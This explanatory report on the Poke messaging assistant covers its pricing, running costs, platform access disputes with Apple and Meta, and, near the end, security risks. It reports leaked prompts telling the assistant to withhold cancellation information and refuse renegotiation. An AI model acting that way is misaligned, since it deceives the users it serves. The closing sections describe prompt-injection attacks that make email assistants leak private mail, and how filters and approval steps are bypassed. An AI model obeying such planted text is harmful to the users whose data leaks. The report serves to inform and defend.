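Among startups, Dotson named Poke, Wajo and Ollie as Instinct's closest rivals. Instinct has no app, so its users text it, phone it or forward it an email. Its agent has a phone number, a mailbox and a cloud computer, so it can call a restaurant or use a website as a human assistant would. Poke relies more on connected services, and on human operators for phone calls. Instinct's agents can also arrange plans with the agents of a user's trusted friends. But Instinct still required an invitation in late September,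 six months after Poke had opened to everyone.

### Which arguments for the price rest on evidence?

Growth was the main argument for the valuation. According to reports around the time of the round, Poke had grown tenfold in a couple of months, which would be remarkable if it started from a large base. But the company published neither the starting number nor the final one, and it is unclear whether the figure referred to users, messages or something else. Poke had also just dropped its waitlist, so some of the growth may have come from people who had been waiting to get in. The investors may have seen better figures in private, as investors usually do before they put in $10 million.

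The evidence for ease of use is better. Heath liked using Poke, and Igene, a frequent flyer, had a recipe working in five minutes. Neither worked for the company. But their accounts cannot show how many people kept using Poke after the first month, which matters more for the value of a consumer product.

The founders had built difficult things before, including the tunnelling machine and Poke, and some of their angels had built large companies. But good founders with famous backers often fail, and many of those angels had invested at the seed price, which was about a third of the April price.

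When it led the seed round, General Catalyst made the broader argument that people were overwhelmed by email, messages and calendar reminders, and that managing them had become an "all-consuming activity". In April it was still a guess that many people wanted help with this, and Muse's 10 million set-ups later confirmed it. But those set-ups also show how quickly a company with billions of existing users could take the market.

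The lack of published revenue is only limited evidence that the price was too high. Startups rarely publish their accounts, and the company had opened to the public just three weeks earlier, so it would have had little to report. Without sales figures, outsiders can't tell whether revenue supported the price. The cost of running Poke for each user was also unknown.

The threat from larger rivals is much better documented now than it was when the investors put in their money. Muse and dots were not yet public products, so it would be unfair to judge the price as if they had been. But the investors knew that Apple controlled the iPhone, that Meta owned WhatsApp and that the AI labs wanted to build assistants. They could reasonably have hoped that Poke would have a year or two to build a large following before those companies released rivals, but Meta launched Muse five months after the round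 was reported.

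## What did Poke cost to run, and what did users pay?

Users have paid between $0 and $136,000 a month for Poke. The company later moved to standard plans, with most features free, Pro at $19 a month and Ultra at $199. It has never published Poke's running costs. The only inside figure comes from the leaked prompts of September 2025, in which the company gave the cost as about $50 a month per user. The cost can't have stayed that high as Poke grew.

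### Why an agent costs more than a chatbot

A company that builds on another firm's language model pays for inference, which means running the model. It usually pays by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, for both the text sent to the model and the text the model produces.

A simple question to a chatbot may need only one model call. The request to watch Friday's flight and warn the person at the airport would need at least seven, on a rough count from the leaked design. The talking model uses one call to read the text and assign two tasks. Two agents each run a search and then read the results, which takes four more calls. One agent then stores the trigger and the talking model writes a reply, which adds another two. The airline's email on Friday sets off another round of calls.

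Each call also costs more than processing the user's short text alone, because the model has to process its instructions every time. The flight request is under 20 tokens long, while just one of the leaked instruction files, which the software directory Glama hosts, is roughly 1,500. Earlier messages, search results and Poke's notes on the user add more tokens.

Standing automations cost money even when the user sends no texts. The founders' first idea was a program that would react to every email notification, according to a customer story by Linq, the firm that connects Poke to iMessage. If a user gets 100 emails a day and Poke uses 1,000 tokens to check each one against the user's triggers, the checks use 3 million tokens a month. The company had good reason to give this job to a "very small" model, because a small model at an assumed 10 cents per million tokens would cost 30 cents a month,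 while a large model at an assumed $5 per million would cost $15.

People who want the best results can spend far more. Semafor's *The man who is paying to see the future* describes a user named Nguyen who pays for his assistant by the token and runs several models repeatedly, sometimes in parallel, to make it more reliable. He would not say how much he spent, but admitted the price shocked him somewhat at first.

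In December 2025, Poke began encouraging users to review recurring automations they hadn't acted on. The company may only have wanted to send fewer unwanted texts, but it also saves money when a user switches off a forgotten automation.

### Haggling with the bouncer

According to Linq, high inference costs forced the company behind Poke to restrict access, and it wanted something livelier than a waitlist. So it created the bouncer, which haggled with each user over the monthly price.

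Users reported widely different prices. In *A Week with Poke Review*, Gabe Perez wrote that he paid $30 a month, while some users paid $3 and others paid nothing. He listed the inconsistent pricing among Poke's faults and advised readers to "haggle hard". In the Product Hunt comments, one person reported being offered $199 a month and another $50. An automated AllMind news summary from spring 2026 gives $10 to $30 a month as the price of real-time features during testing. That may have been the usual range, but several users reported prices outside it.

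It also conflicts with the leaked prompts, in which the company told the model that Poke cost around $50 a month per user to run, that this was confidential, and that most users were "paying much more than that". If that was true, Perez's $30 was about $20 less than the average cost per user, and most other users were paying well above the range in AllMind's summary.

The company may have had a reason to exaggerate the cost. In the same instructions, it told the model to refuse to renegotiate, and a high cost figure would have helped justify the existing price. But this part of the prompt was for users who had already agreed to a price, so it was not simply a script for the initial haggling. Nobody has confirmed the $50 figure, which is best treated as a rough estimate for a small group of heavy early users.

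Some users thought Poke was a bad deal. One enjoyed the negotiation but found the cost very high without being able to try the features first. Another posted a one-star review, apparently drafted by Poke itself, complaining that basic email checks took more than 15 minutes and that the service cost two and a half times as much as ChatGPT Plus. But a third, who received thousands of emails at work, called Poke a life changer. All three were judging the early product at negotiated prices, before the company sold Ultra as a standard plan.

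### From personal prices to three plans

Poke still set prices individually after its waitlist ended in March 2026. ChatAI's *New AI Agent ‘Poke’ Brings Automation to iPhone Messages and SMS* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the TechCrunch report, describes a price based on what each user's automations cost the company. Requests that could wait might stay free, but users paid for work that had to happen in real time, such as monitoring every incoming email or checking in for a flight.

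Yopedia, a wiki that gives no sources, lists more specific figures, including a price of $18.85 a month for Stanford students and limits on Poke's losses of $5 a month per free user and $20 per paying user. The student price is at least close to the $19 that the company later charged everyone for Pro. If the limits are real, the company was willing to lose money even on paying users.

In *Choose a plan to get started*, Poke set out three plans and promised that "every plan gets all of Poke". Despite that promise, free users could connect their email, calendar and apps, but only Pro and Ultra included real-time background automations and the frontier models. Ultra had the highest limits on automations.

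These differences closely follow Poke's costs. Background automations keep running even when the user isn't watching, and frontier models make each step more expensive. Ultra subscribers can pay more than $199 if they use up their credits and continue at pay-as-you-go rates.

Ultra also has a labour cost because it includes the human operators. If an operator cost the company $25 an hour, eight hours of work for a subscriber in a month would use up the whole subscription fee, leaving nothing to cover the cost of running models.

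### The billionaire who paid $136,000

The headline about billionaires refers to one customer. According to Heath, Poke quoted an unnamed billionaire $136,000 a month, and he paid it. The notes to the podcast episode *OpenClaw for normies is here*, in which Heath and Hamburger interviewed von Hagen, also describe the billionaire as paying that amount. Neither account includes the number of months he paid.

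Running costs can't plausibly explain the $136,000 price, which would pay for 2,720 users at the leaked average of $50. Heath says Poke's price depended partly on how people used it and partly on what the service seemed to be worth to them. TechCrunch's account from the same week, as ChatAI summarises it, mentions only cost. The billionaire's bill fits Heath's account much better.

He is not a good guide to how much people in general would pay. His monthly fee equals the combined fees of about 7,160 Pro subscribers, so one such customer could make average revenue per user look healthy while almost everyone else paid little or nothing. If he stayed for a year, he would pay $1.6 million.

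### Should an assistant set its own user's price?

The company had some reasonable grounds for setting a different price for each user. Someone with a busy inbox and a dozen automations costs more to serve than someone who sets a weekly reminder, so a single price would make light users subsidize heavy ones. Haggling also let newcomers try talking with Poke before they paid, and it limited demand while inference was expensive.

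These reasons support charging by use, but they don't justify charging one person $3 and another $30 for similar access just because the second was worse at haggling. The system favoured people who were confident, had time to argue and knew the first offer was negotiable.

Another argument for charging customers according to what the service is worth to them is that rich users can pay for poorer ones. At a loss of $5 a month per free user, the billionaire's fee would have covered 27,200 of them. Universities similarly charge wealthy families full tuition and give others a discount. But they usually publish the full price, while Poke's users had no list price to compare with their offer.

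A more serious problem is that Poke was bargaining with the people it was supposed to work for. Once connected to someone's email, it could in principle find their salary, their other subscriptions and signs of how much they had come to depend on it. There is no evidence that the company used private email to set prices, but it had an incentive to, and users would have found it hard to tell if it did.

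The leaked prompts raise some concern about how the company saw its relationship with users. The company planned to let users renegotiate "soon", with the outcome depending on the quality of their feedback and whether Poke liked them. It also told the model never to mention how to cancel unless a user explicitly asked. An assistant acting purely in the user's interest would tell them when any subscription, including its own, was no longer worth the money.

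Published prices removed most of this problem. A user who pays $19 for Pro knows what other subscribers pay and doesn't have to argue for that price. Ultra's charges for extra usage are less predictable, but they at least depend on use.

### Creators, phone lines and a domain name

The payments to recipe authors were small by comparison. At 10 cents to $1 per new user, 100,000 sign-ups through recipes would cost the company between $10,000 and $100,000. That is cheap if the new users stay, but many would join on the free plan. At a loss of $5 a month, a free user would cost more in the first month than the highest payment to the recipe's author.

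The scheme could also attract people who sign up friends or fake accounts for the money. Public descriptions of it include no requirement that new users stay active.

Messaging is another cost. Poke started on Linq with one phone line, grew to about twenty, and had hundreds just before the September launch. Linq's fees are private, although Poke's maker told Linq that some alternatives were significantly more expensive. On other channels, the cost also depends on the terms Apple and Meta set.

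In the leaked prompts, the company wrote that it had paid $600,000 for the web address poke.com. That is 4% of the $15 million seed round.

### How long could $25 million last?

The best-known measure of Poke's size is 100 million messages in three months. *Cognition收购Poke AI个性成Devin竞争新优势* (2026), a 25 July report by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, gives that total for the most recent three months, roughly late April to late July. Rohit Malhotra, who writes the newsletter Partner Growth, gives the same total without specifying which three months, and adds that Poke had hundreds of thousands of users.

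Neither says whether the total includes the messages Poke sent. CFi.CN's wording, "message volume on the platform", suggests it does. If so, users may have written fewer than half of the messages counted, since Poke often texts first and splits its longer replies into several texts.

For comparison, about 6,000 testers exchanged more than 200,000 texts a month with Poke in the summer of 2025, according to NeuronFeed. If both figures count messages the same way, monthly volume grew to roughly 170 times that level within a year.

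The table shows what 100 million messages over three months would cost at three assumed prices per message. The third column shows how long the $25 million from the two reported rounds would last if the company had no revenue or other expenses. The last column shows how many Pro subscriptions would cover the cost of the messages.

| Assumed cost per message | Monthly bill | How long $25 million lasts | Pro subscribers needed |
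|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $333,000 | 75 months | about 17,500 |
| 3 cents | $1 million | 25 months | about 52,600 |
| 10 cents | $3.3 million | 7.5 months | about 175,400 |

In practice the money would run out sooner. Ten employees at an assumed $250,000 a year each, including taxes and benefits, would add about $208,000 a month in costs and shorten the 25 months in the middle row to less than 21. The company had also spent some of its seed money before April, and its message volume was growing. Revenue would make the money last longer, but Pro subscribers cost more to serve than free users, so the last column is a minimum.

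A cost of a few cents per message is plausible. Suppose the seven calls in the flight example use 5,000 tokens each, or 35,000 in total, and Poke and the user exchange three or four texts. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, the request costs 3.5 cents, or about 1 cent per text. At $5 per million, each text costs about 5 cents. Actual bills depend on the mix of models, and AI labs often charge more for text a model writes and less for text it has recently read.

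The leaked figure of $50 per user per month implies a much higher cost. The testers of summer 2025 each exchanged about 33 texts a month, so $50 per user is about $1.50 per text. At that rate, the volume reported in July 2026 would have cost $50 million a month, twice the total raised in the company's two rounds. Either the $50 was exaggerated or the cost per text had fallen enormously. A shift from heavy early users to casual free ones would explain part of such a fall, because much of the cost comes from background work that produces no text.

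Yopedia's loss limits suggest a result closer to the middle of the table. If Poke had 300,000 free users and lost the full $5 on each, it would lose $1.5 million a month, and $25 million would last almost 17 months.

### Growth before profit

According to ChatAI, von Hagen told TechCrunch that the company was aiming for growth, not income. He wanted to build a product for a billion people and considered monetization secondary.

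This is a common strategy for consumer startups, and it can work if each new user costs almost nothing or if costs fall quickly. Poke had some hope that its costs would fall quickly, because it could move work to cheaper models as they improved. But an agent that reads people's email all day is expensive to give away. With a billion users, a monthly loss of 10 cents per user would come to $100 million a month.

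CFi.CN reported that Poke was still unprofitable in July because of its high running costs, and Malhotra wrote that it had never made a profit or disclosed its revenue. He also claimed, without giving a source, that Poke "lost money on every message". Even if Poke lost money overall, it probably didn't lose money on the billionaire's messages.

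## Who decides whether Poke can use iMessage and WhatsApp?

Apple decides whether Poke can use iMessage, and Meta decides whether it can use WhatsApp. Since June 2026, however, the European Commission has required Meta to give rival assistants free access to WhatsApp in Europe, and Brazil's competition authority has issued a similar order. Poke runs on other companies' messaging services, so each of those companies can cut it off from some of its users.

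| Channel | How Poke gets in | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| SMS | Phone numbers on the carriers' networks | The carriers |
| Telegram | A bot account, open to any developer | Telegram |
| iMessage, at first | Phone lines from Linq | Linq or Apple |
| iMessage, since June 2026 | Apple's Messages for Business | Apple |
| WhatsApp | Meta's interface for businesses | Meta, within regulators' limits in Europe and Brazil |

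### SMS and Telegram

An SMS passes through phone carriers, which filter out messages they consider spam. In the United States, a business that sends texts from software normally has to register and describe what it will send. Carriers may block its texts if it doesn't register, texts people without their consent or ignores requests to stop. They have wide discretion because in 2018 the Federal Communications Commission classified text messaging as an "information service", which carriers have no general duty to deliver.

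An assistant that texts first has to be careful with SMS, because an automatic filter may have trouble distinguishing a reminder the user requested from an advertisement. But no single company controls SMS, and it works on every phone, so it is Poke's best fallback, even though it lacks typing indicators and read receipts.

Telegram is the easiest to join. A developer asks an automated account called BotFather for a bot and gets a secret token that lets a program read and send messages as that bot. Telegram charges nothing for this and doesn't review the bot first. The user has to start the conversation, but the bot can then write at any time, which suits an assistant that mostly texts unprompted. Telegram can still remove a bot that breaks its terms.

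Poke became available on Telegram in February 2026, the month after Meta's ban on rival assistants took effect on WhatsApp. The company may have wanted a replacement for WhatsApp, although far fewer people in western Europe use Telegram.

### Reaching iMessage through Linq

Apple has no public interface for outside software to send ordinary iMessages, so Poke's maker paid Linq to supply phone lines and pass messages between those lines and Poke's software. To the user, Poke looked like any other contact with a phone number.

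This arrangement depended on Linq, which could raise its prices or drop Poke as a customer, and on Apple, which could block the lines. In December 2023, Apple blocked Beeper Mini, an app that gave Android phones unofficial access to iMessage, within days of its launch. Apple said it was protecting users' privacy and security. Linq's method may have differed from Beeper's, and Apple is not known to have acted against Linq, but Poke had no agreement with Apple to rely on if Apple blocked the lines.

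The April investors bought their shares while Poke was still in this position. Apple's review of Poke took months, so it had probably begun by the time the round was reported, and the company could have told investors about it.

### What Apple approved in June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Apple approved Poke for Messages for Business, its official system for conversations between organisations and customers in its Messages app. *Apple approves Poke as the first AI agent* (Perez, 2026) reports that the system's usual users were airlines, retailers and hotel chains, and that Apple had not allowed stand-alone AI agents to use it before. *Apple's Messages app on iPhone now has a third-party AI agent* (Christoffel, 2026) calls the arrangement a "workaround" because Poke entered Messages through a system built for customer service.

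Apple's main conditions are that Poke identifies itself as an AI, offers human support and follows Apple's design rules. The company also pays Apple an undisclosed fee for each user.

The first condition was probably a small burden for Poke, since an assistant can admit to being an AI and still banter. Human support could be a much larger burden for a company that had ten employees in April, but it fits how the platform already worked. Webex's *Apple Messages for Business*, a sales page from a firm that connects businesses to the system, advertises a handover from automated replies to a human agent.

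Webex explains on the same page that the customer always starts the conversation, so a new user has to text Poke before Poke can text them. That is a small obstacle for someone who has just decided to sign up, but it means Poke can't use the channel to approach strangers.

Official approval made Poke's access to iPhone users more secure, but it also subjected Poke to a fee that Apple can raise and conditions that Apple can enforce. Neither applied while Poke reached those users through Linq. If Poke also kept its Linq lines, it would have a second way to reach iPhone users, but Apple could block that too.

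### Was Poke the "first and only" approved agent?

iGeeksBlog reported that the company had announced on X that Poke was the first AI agent approved to text on Apple Messages, and Perez also reported that it was the first. TechWyse's *Apple Grants First AI Agent Access to iMessage via Messages for Business* called Poke the "first and only" one. That may have been true on 4 June, but a report from the day of the first approval can't establish that Poke remained the only one.

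By the autumn, people could also text Poke's rivals Instinct and OpenAI's dots. These rivals may have used SMS or a supplier like Linq, so this doesn't show that Apple had approved them.

iGeeksBlog described Apple's approval of Poke as a narrow move. Apple had not opened iMessage to AI agents in general, so other developers would still need its permission to get the same access. Poke's lead over other startups would last only until Apple approved another one.

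### Why did Meta shut chatbots out of WhatsApp?

Businesses connect their software to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API, an interface that Meta runs. Poke used the same interface as shops and travel agents. On 15 October 2025, Meta added a clause on "AI Providers" to its terms. The clause, quoted in the Italian Competition Authority's (2025) decision on the case, bars these providers from the interface when AI is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" they offer, and lets Meta decide at its "sole discretion" whether that is so.

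A restaurant could therefore still use AI to take orders on WhatsApp, but Poke could not offer an AI assistant there. The rule applied to new services immediately, while those already on WhatsApp, including Poke, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, had until 15 January 2026. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, which had been built into WhatsApp in Europe since March 2025, remained available.

Meta gave several reasons for barring rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp. WhatsApp said the interface was not designed for distributing chatbots, according to *EU investigating Meta over policy change that bans rival AI chatbots*. A spokesperson later said chatbots had "put a strain on our systems", according to LexisNexis' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*. Meta also argued that AI companies had other ways to reach people, including email services, partnerships and operating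 systems, according to GDN Online.

The first reason is hard to reconcile with what Meta had told developers earlier. The Italian authority found that Meta had encouraged AI conversations on WhatsApp since 2022 and had published a document on helping developers "create innovative AIs" for it. Until November 2024, Meta charged chatbot companies for their conversations with users. The Spanish company Elcano, which makes an assistant called Luzia, said its payments to Meta rose from about $5,000 a month to more than $1 million a little over a year later. Meta then made replies to users free for all businesses, expressly including AI conversations.

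Meta may well have had a real problem with the load on its systems, since people send far more messages to an assistant than to an airline. But it had recently dropped a charge that could have paid for extra capacity. OpenAI also offered money and staff to help run the infrastructure, and Elcano asked Meta to exempt at least some types of message. According to the authority, neither proposal succeeded. This makes it harder to believe that a total ban was the only way to deal with the load.

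### What Poke's maker told the Italian authority

The Interaction Company spoke at a hearing in Italy on 16 December 2025. It had focused on iMessage in the United States and WhatsApp in Europe because each was the most widely used messaging app in its market. Poke was still at an early stage in Europe, but the company argued that it could not reach a significant scale without WhatsApp and that the ban would have an "immediate and potentially existential" impact.

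It rejected the idea of moving Poke into its own app. It said Poke's value came from being where people already talked to friends and family, and that a separate app would lose most of Poke's users. It also pointed out that Meta had chosen WhatsApp as the main place to distribute Meta AI, so Meta could hardly claim that the channel didn't matter.

The company said in evidence that the ban would seriously damage its ability to raise capital. That now looks overstated. The company lost WhatsApp in Europe when the ban took effect in January, but it still raised money on good terms in a round reported less than three months later, in April. Investors may have cared mainly about the American business, or expected regulators to overturn the ban.

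The company also told the authority that WhatsApp charged it for exchanges with users, so Meta was already earning money from Poke. This complicates Meta's later complaint about free access. The claim is plausible even though replies were free, because Poke had to use approved templates outside WhatsApp's 24-hour window. These normally cost money, and Poke would have needed them often.

### Was the company a complainant?

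In Italy, The Interaction Company joined a case already under way. The authority had opened the case in July 2025, before Meta's new rule existed, over the way Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. It widened the investigation on 25 November to cover the ban. The Interaction Company asked to intervene on 1 December, and the authority admitted it the same day. Dataconomy reported that the company had filed a complaint in Italy, but the authority's decision mentions only the request to intervene.

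Elcano and Brainlogic AI, which makes an assistant called Zapia, filed the Brazilian complaint on 21 November 2025, according to Brazil's competition authority, CADE (2026). The company did not bring this case either.

The Interaction Company, which makes Poke, was very probably a complainant in the EU case. GDN Online reported that the Commission had acted after complaints from the company, the French startup Agentik and a Spanish rival. The Commission's statements come close to confirming this without naming any complainant. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026), who is in charge of EU competition policy, listed Poke among the assistants that had used WhatsApp before the ban. She also said that half of the complainants were American AI companies. That requires an even number of complainants, so there must have been at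 least one besides the three in the news report.

### Italy and Brazil act first

On 22 December 2025 the Italian authority ordered interim measures requiring Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while the investigation continued. "Meta should have suspended the policy worldwide, not just in Italy," von Hagen said, according to Dataconomy, and he called on the Commission to follow Italy's example.

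The Italian authority closed its case in June 2026 without deciding whether Meta had broken the law, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* reported. The case had covered only Italy because the Commission was investigating the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In April the Commission extended its own case to Italy, and the Italian authority lost its power to apply the EU rule in question.

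In Brazil, CADE's investigators suspended the new terms on 12 January 2026, three days before the ban was due to take full effect. Ten days later, a federal court in Brasília blocked the suspension, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal District Court suspended Administrative Council for Economic Defense preventive measure*. On 4 March, CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld its investigators' order. The federal court later withdrew its objection and ruled that the measure was proportionate, according to CADE's legal bulletin.

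CADE also decided that Meta had not fully complied. In April the tribunal upheld a fine and ordered Meta to let chatbots operate without additional charges. The fine grows daily until Meta proves it has fully complied, according to CADE's minutes, *Ata de Sessão de Julgamento* (2026).

The order is still temporary, and CADE has not announced a final ruling on whether Meta's terms were illegal. Poke could benefit from the order without being a party, because CADE suspended the terms for AI providers in general.

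### From a ban to a fee in Europe

The Commission opened its investigation in December 2025. On 9 February 2026 it sent Meta a formal list of charges and warned that it might impose interim measures (*Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*, 2026). On 4 March Meta changed its policy to let rival assistants return to WhatsApp for a fee.

Von Hagen called this "malicious compliance", meaning that Meta appeared to give way while keeping its rivals out. The Commission similarly found, in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), that the fee was, at first sight, equivalent in practice to the earlier ban. Ribera told reporters that the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors", but gave no figures.

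In May Meta offered a month of free access to WhatsApp, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. This was unlikely to satisfy a startup like Poke, which would have had to attract users to WhatsApp without knowing whether it could afford to keep them there in June.

On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025 and gave it five working days to comply. The order lasts until the end of the investigation or June 2029, whichever comes first. It was only the second order of this kind under the EU's current competition procedure, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. (The Commission misprinted the year as 2009 in its press release, which may be why GDN Online described the new order as the first in 17 years.)

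If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover. The Italian authority put Meta's 2024 turnover at €152 billion, so the maximum fine would be about €15 billion. The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or roughly €21 million.

Meta said it would appeal. It argued that the Commission had let OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it, and called this "regulatory overreach" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

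Meta's argument is reasonable for OpenAI, which can easily afford to pay, but weaker for a company of ten people. Poke's maker told Ferrari and Crofts (2026), in *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action*, that it was open to "reasonable" charges and would rather pay per user than per message. Per-user pricing would suit a product that splits one answer into several texts and often messages users first. It would also resemble the fee the company had just accepted from Apple.

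The company told The Irish Times that it was "very happy" with the order, and by 11 June it had confirmed that Poke would return to WhatsApp in Europe. But the order may not make all of Poke's messages free. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the restored conditions include free service messages, which are the replies a business sends after a user writes. If WhatsApp charges for template messages as it did before the ban, Poke still has to pay for many of the reminders it sends more than 24 hours after a user's last message.

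### Could Meta still win?

The Commission published the full text of its decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored meaningful access. In December the order was still in force, the main investigation was still open, and no ruling on Meta's appeal had been reported.

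So far the Commission has found only that Meta appears to have broken the law, and it must meet a higher standard of proof to win the main case. The law firm Steptoe, in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, expects the case to depend on whether rivals need the interface or merely find it attractive. Steptoe also notes that in 2001 a court suspended interim measures against IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, within a few months. The Commission eventually withdrew them.

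Meta can use Poke's own history to argue that the company doesn't need WhatsApp. Poke called WhatsApp essential, then raised money and grew quickly while it was shut out of WhatsApp in most of Europe. The Commission can answer that this growth probably came mostly from the United States, where iMessage matters more, and so proves little about Europe.

The Commission may not have to show that WhatsApp is indispensable, though. The Italian authority relied on a February 2025 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice about Google's refusal to make Android Auto, its car system, work with an app for charging electric cars. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for outsiders to use, excluding one of them can be illegal even if that outsider could do business without the platform. WhatsApp's business interface looks like that kind of platform, since Meta built it for other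 companies and invited chatbots onto it. Meta's best defense is probably that it built the interface for customer service and never meant it to carry rival assistants.

### Would users follow Poke to another channel?

The best evidence on whether users will follow an assistant from a messaging app to its own app comes from other assistants. When Elcano tried to move Luzia's users from WhatsApp to its own app in 2024, Luzia's total monthly users fell by 50% to 60%. OpenAI told the Italian authority that ChatGPT had gained tens of millions of users on WhatsApp within months, most of whom had never used ChatGPT before. When OpenAI encouraged them to switch to its app, only a tiny share did.

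Both companies wanted the authority to act against Meta, so they had reason to choose their most alarming figures. Still, their accounts agree, and OpenAI's is striking because ChatGPT was already the world's best-known chatbot. If its users would not download a free app, a startup has little chance of persuading most of its own users to download one.

Poke also benefits from using other companies' channels. New users don't have to install anything, and WhatsApp has more than 2 billion users worldwide, including over 37 million in Italy, or more than half the country's population. A startup with $25 million could not build an audience that large for its own app.

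Poke is better placed than Luzia was to survive losing a channel. Moving from WhatsApp to SMS or Telegram doesn't require a new app, and the company stores its notes on each user itself, so in principle the assistant could remember them after the switch. Users would lose the convenience of having Poke alongside their other conversations, and some would leave. But someone who has connected their email and set up a dozen automations has more reason to follow Poke than someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a question.

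The danger is greatest in the United States, where Apple and Meta own the main channels and also compete with Poke. Apple has Siri, and Meta offers Muse on WhatsApp. If Apple withdrew its approval, Poke's American users would have to fall back on SMS or Telegram. The Commission's order doesn't apply there, and Poke would have no similar order to invoke.

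## What can go wrong when an assistant reads your mail and acts for you?

The most serious danger is that someone hides instructions in an email to a Poke user and Poke follows them. It might then pass private mail to a stranger or send messages the user never wanted. Researchers have tricked other AI agents this way many times. No such attack on Poke or data breach at the company is publicly known, but neither is any independent test of its security.

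Ordinary mistakes are more likely. Poke's release notes open with a warning that it can make mistakes and that users should verify anything important. In the winter of 2025–26, the company fixed bugs that had made Poke drop copied recipients from replies, use placeholder addresses in drafts, and send system messages to several users in calendar invitations. A user reading a draft can catch a wrong address more easily than a missing recipient.

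### What Poke holds

A user who connects Gmail or Outlook gives Poke access to their mail, calendar and contacts, often going back years. Many users also connect work tools or fitness trackers. Poke also keeps its own notes on the user, and it can send email, change the calendar and operate a web browser.

Email is the most sensitive of these because banks, shops and employers send password resets and login codes there. In the prompts leaked in September 2025, the company listed standard labels for links that Poke passes on from emails, including password reset, login and payment links. Someone who gained control of Poke's access to an inbox might therefore be able to take over accounts that the user had never connected to Poke.

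Poke can still do less damage than OpenClaw, which can have much deeper access to the user's computer. According to Yopedia, an unsourced wiki, Poke can't open files on the user's computer or make financial transactions.

### How can an email give Poke orders?

Prompt injection is text placed in an email, web page or file that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. In a harmless example from Wikipedia, someone asks a model to translate a sentence from English to French, but the sentence is an instruction to ignore the request and write "You have been hacked!", and the model does so. A human translator would recognise the sentence as text to translate, but a language model receives the request and the sentence as one piece of text and can't reliably tell which part is the instruction.

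Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, says it becomes dangerous when an assistant has a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three limits the damage. An assistant that reads private mail but can't send anything might mislead its user, but it can't pass the mail to an attacker. Poke has all three, and it would be much less useful without them. It reads private mail, anyone who knows a user's email address can put text in front of it, and it can write to anyone.

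An assistant can also leak information without sending an email. The security firm PromptArmor found that when a user asked the email assistant Superhuman to summarise recent mail, one malicious message could make it copy the contents of dozens of others, some of them financial, legal or medical, into an attacker's online form. Filters that look for suspicious text give only limited protection. Willison described how researchers got past the ones in Microsoft's Copilot.

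### How often do these attacks work?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 different models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and passed a test for concealing it from the user. About 3.2% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

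The attackers could see the agent's whole conversation, which a stranger emailing a Poke user could not, so real attacks might succeed less often. But even if assistants failed only 0.5% of the time, one bulk email to 100,000 users would hijack about 500 assistants.

Email attacks succeeded more often in *LivePI* (2026), a test that compared different routes into an agent, with success rates from 2% to 20% depending on the model. One goal of the attacks was to make the agent read recent private mail and forward a summary to an outsider, which is close to the worst case for Poke. Attacks through group chats worked on every model tested. The researchers partly attributed this to how the agent software handled chat messages, so a better model alone would probably not have stopped these attacks.

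*INFUSE* (2026) reports a still higher average attack success rate across 19 models, at 19.6% when another language model judged the results and 15.4% by a simpler automatic check. A spending limit cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs short, which made its rate appear much lower, at 3.2%. The agents also did worse at their normal tasks when under attack.

The three tests used different attacks and definitions of success, so they don't show that agents became easier to hijack between March and October. None of them included Poke. Their results make it unlikely that any agent built on current models is immune, and Poke's maker has published nothing to suggest that Poke is an exception.

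Poke chooses a different model for each task, and in the competition, resistance to attack depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. Poke may therefore be well protected during one request and poorly protected during the next. Mixing models is not much of a defence by itself, because attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time. It is unknown how well the small model that checks incoming mail for triggers would resist a malicious email.

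### What do the company's safeguards cover?

Poke's basic protection is a set of labels that show the conversational model where each message came from. These labels help only if the model follows them, and prompt injection works by getting models to ignore their developers' instructions.

Other software can also weaken the labels. In May 2026 an automated scan by the security company Snyk (2026) flagged a third-party add-on that sends passages from web pages to Poke, rating the risk as medium. Poke treats these messages as the user's own, so it could act on a stranger's text as if the user had written it. Snyk examined only the add-on, not Poke itself.

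#### Approval before important actions

According to Yopedia, Poke asks for approval before it emails other people, deletes data, invites anyone to an event or changes a connected service, but it sets personal reminders and edits the user's calendar without asking. The approval step is probably the most valuable safeguard against prompt injection, because an attacker who tricks Poke into drafting an email still needs the user to approve it.

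Asking for approval protects users only if they read the draft. In the leaked prompts, the company told Poke to count any positive emoji as a yes, including a smiley or a party popper. Someone who reacted to a joke in Poke's message could have sent an email by accident. Users can also approve an automation in advance and may never see the message it sends.

It is also unclear how firmly Poke enforces its approval rule. In September 2025 the rule was an instruction to the model. Yopedia mentions a dedicated tool for requesting approval, but not whether the software blocks an email if the model skips that step. Without such a block, a hijacked model could ignore the instruction and send email unapproved. If Poke's browser can submit web forms without approval, private information could also leave that way, with no email for the user to check.

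#### Limited permissions

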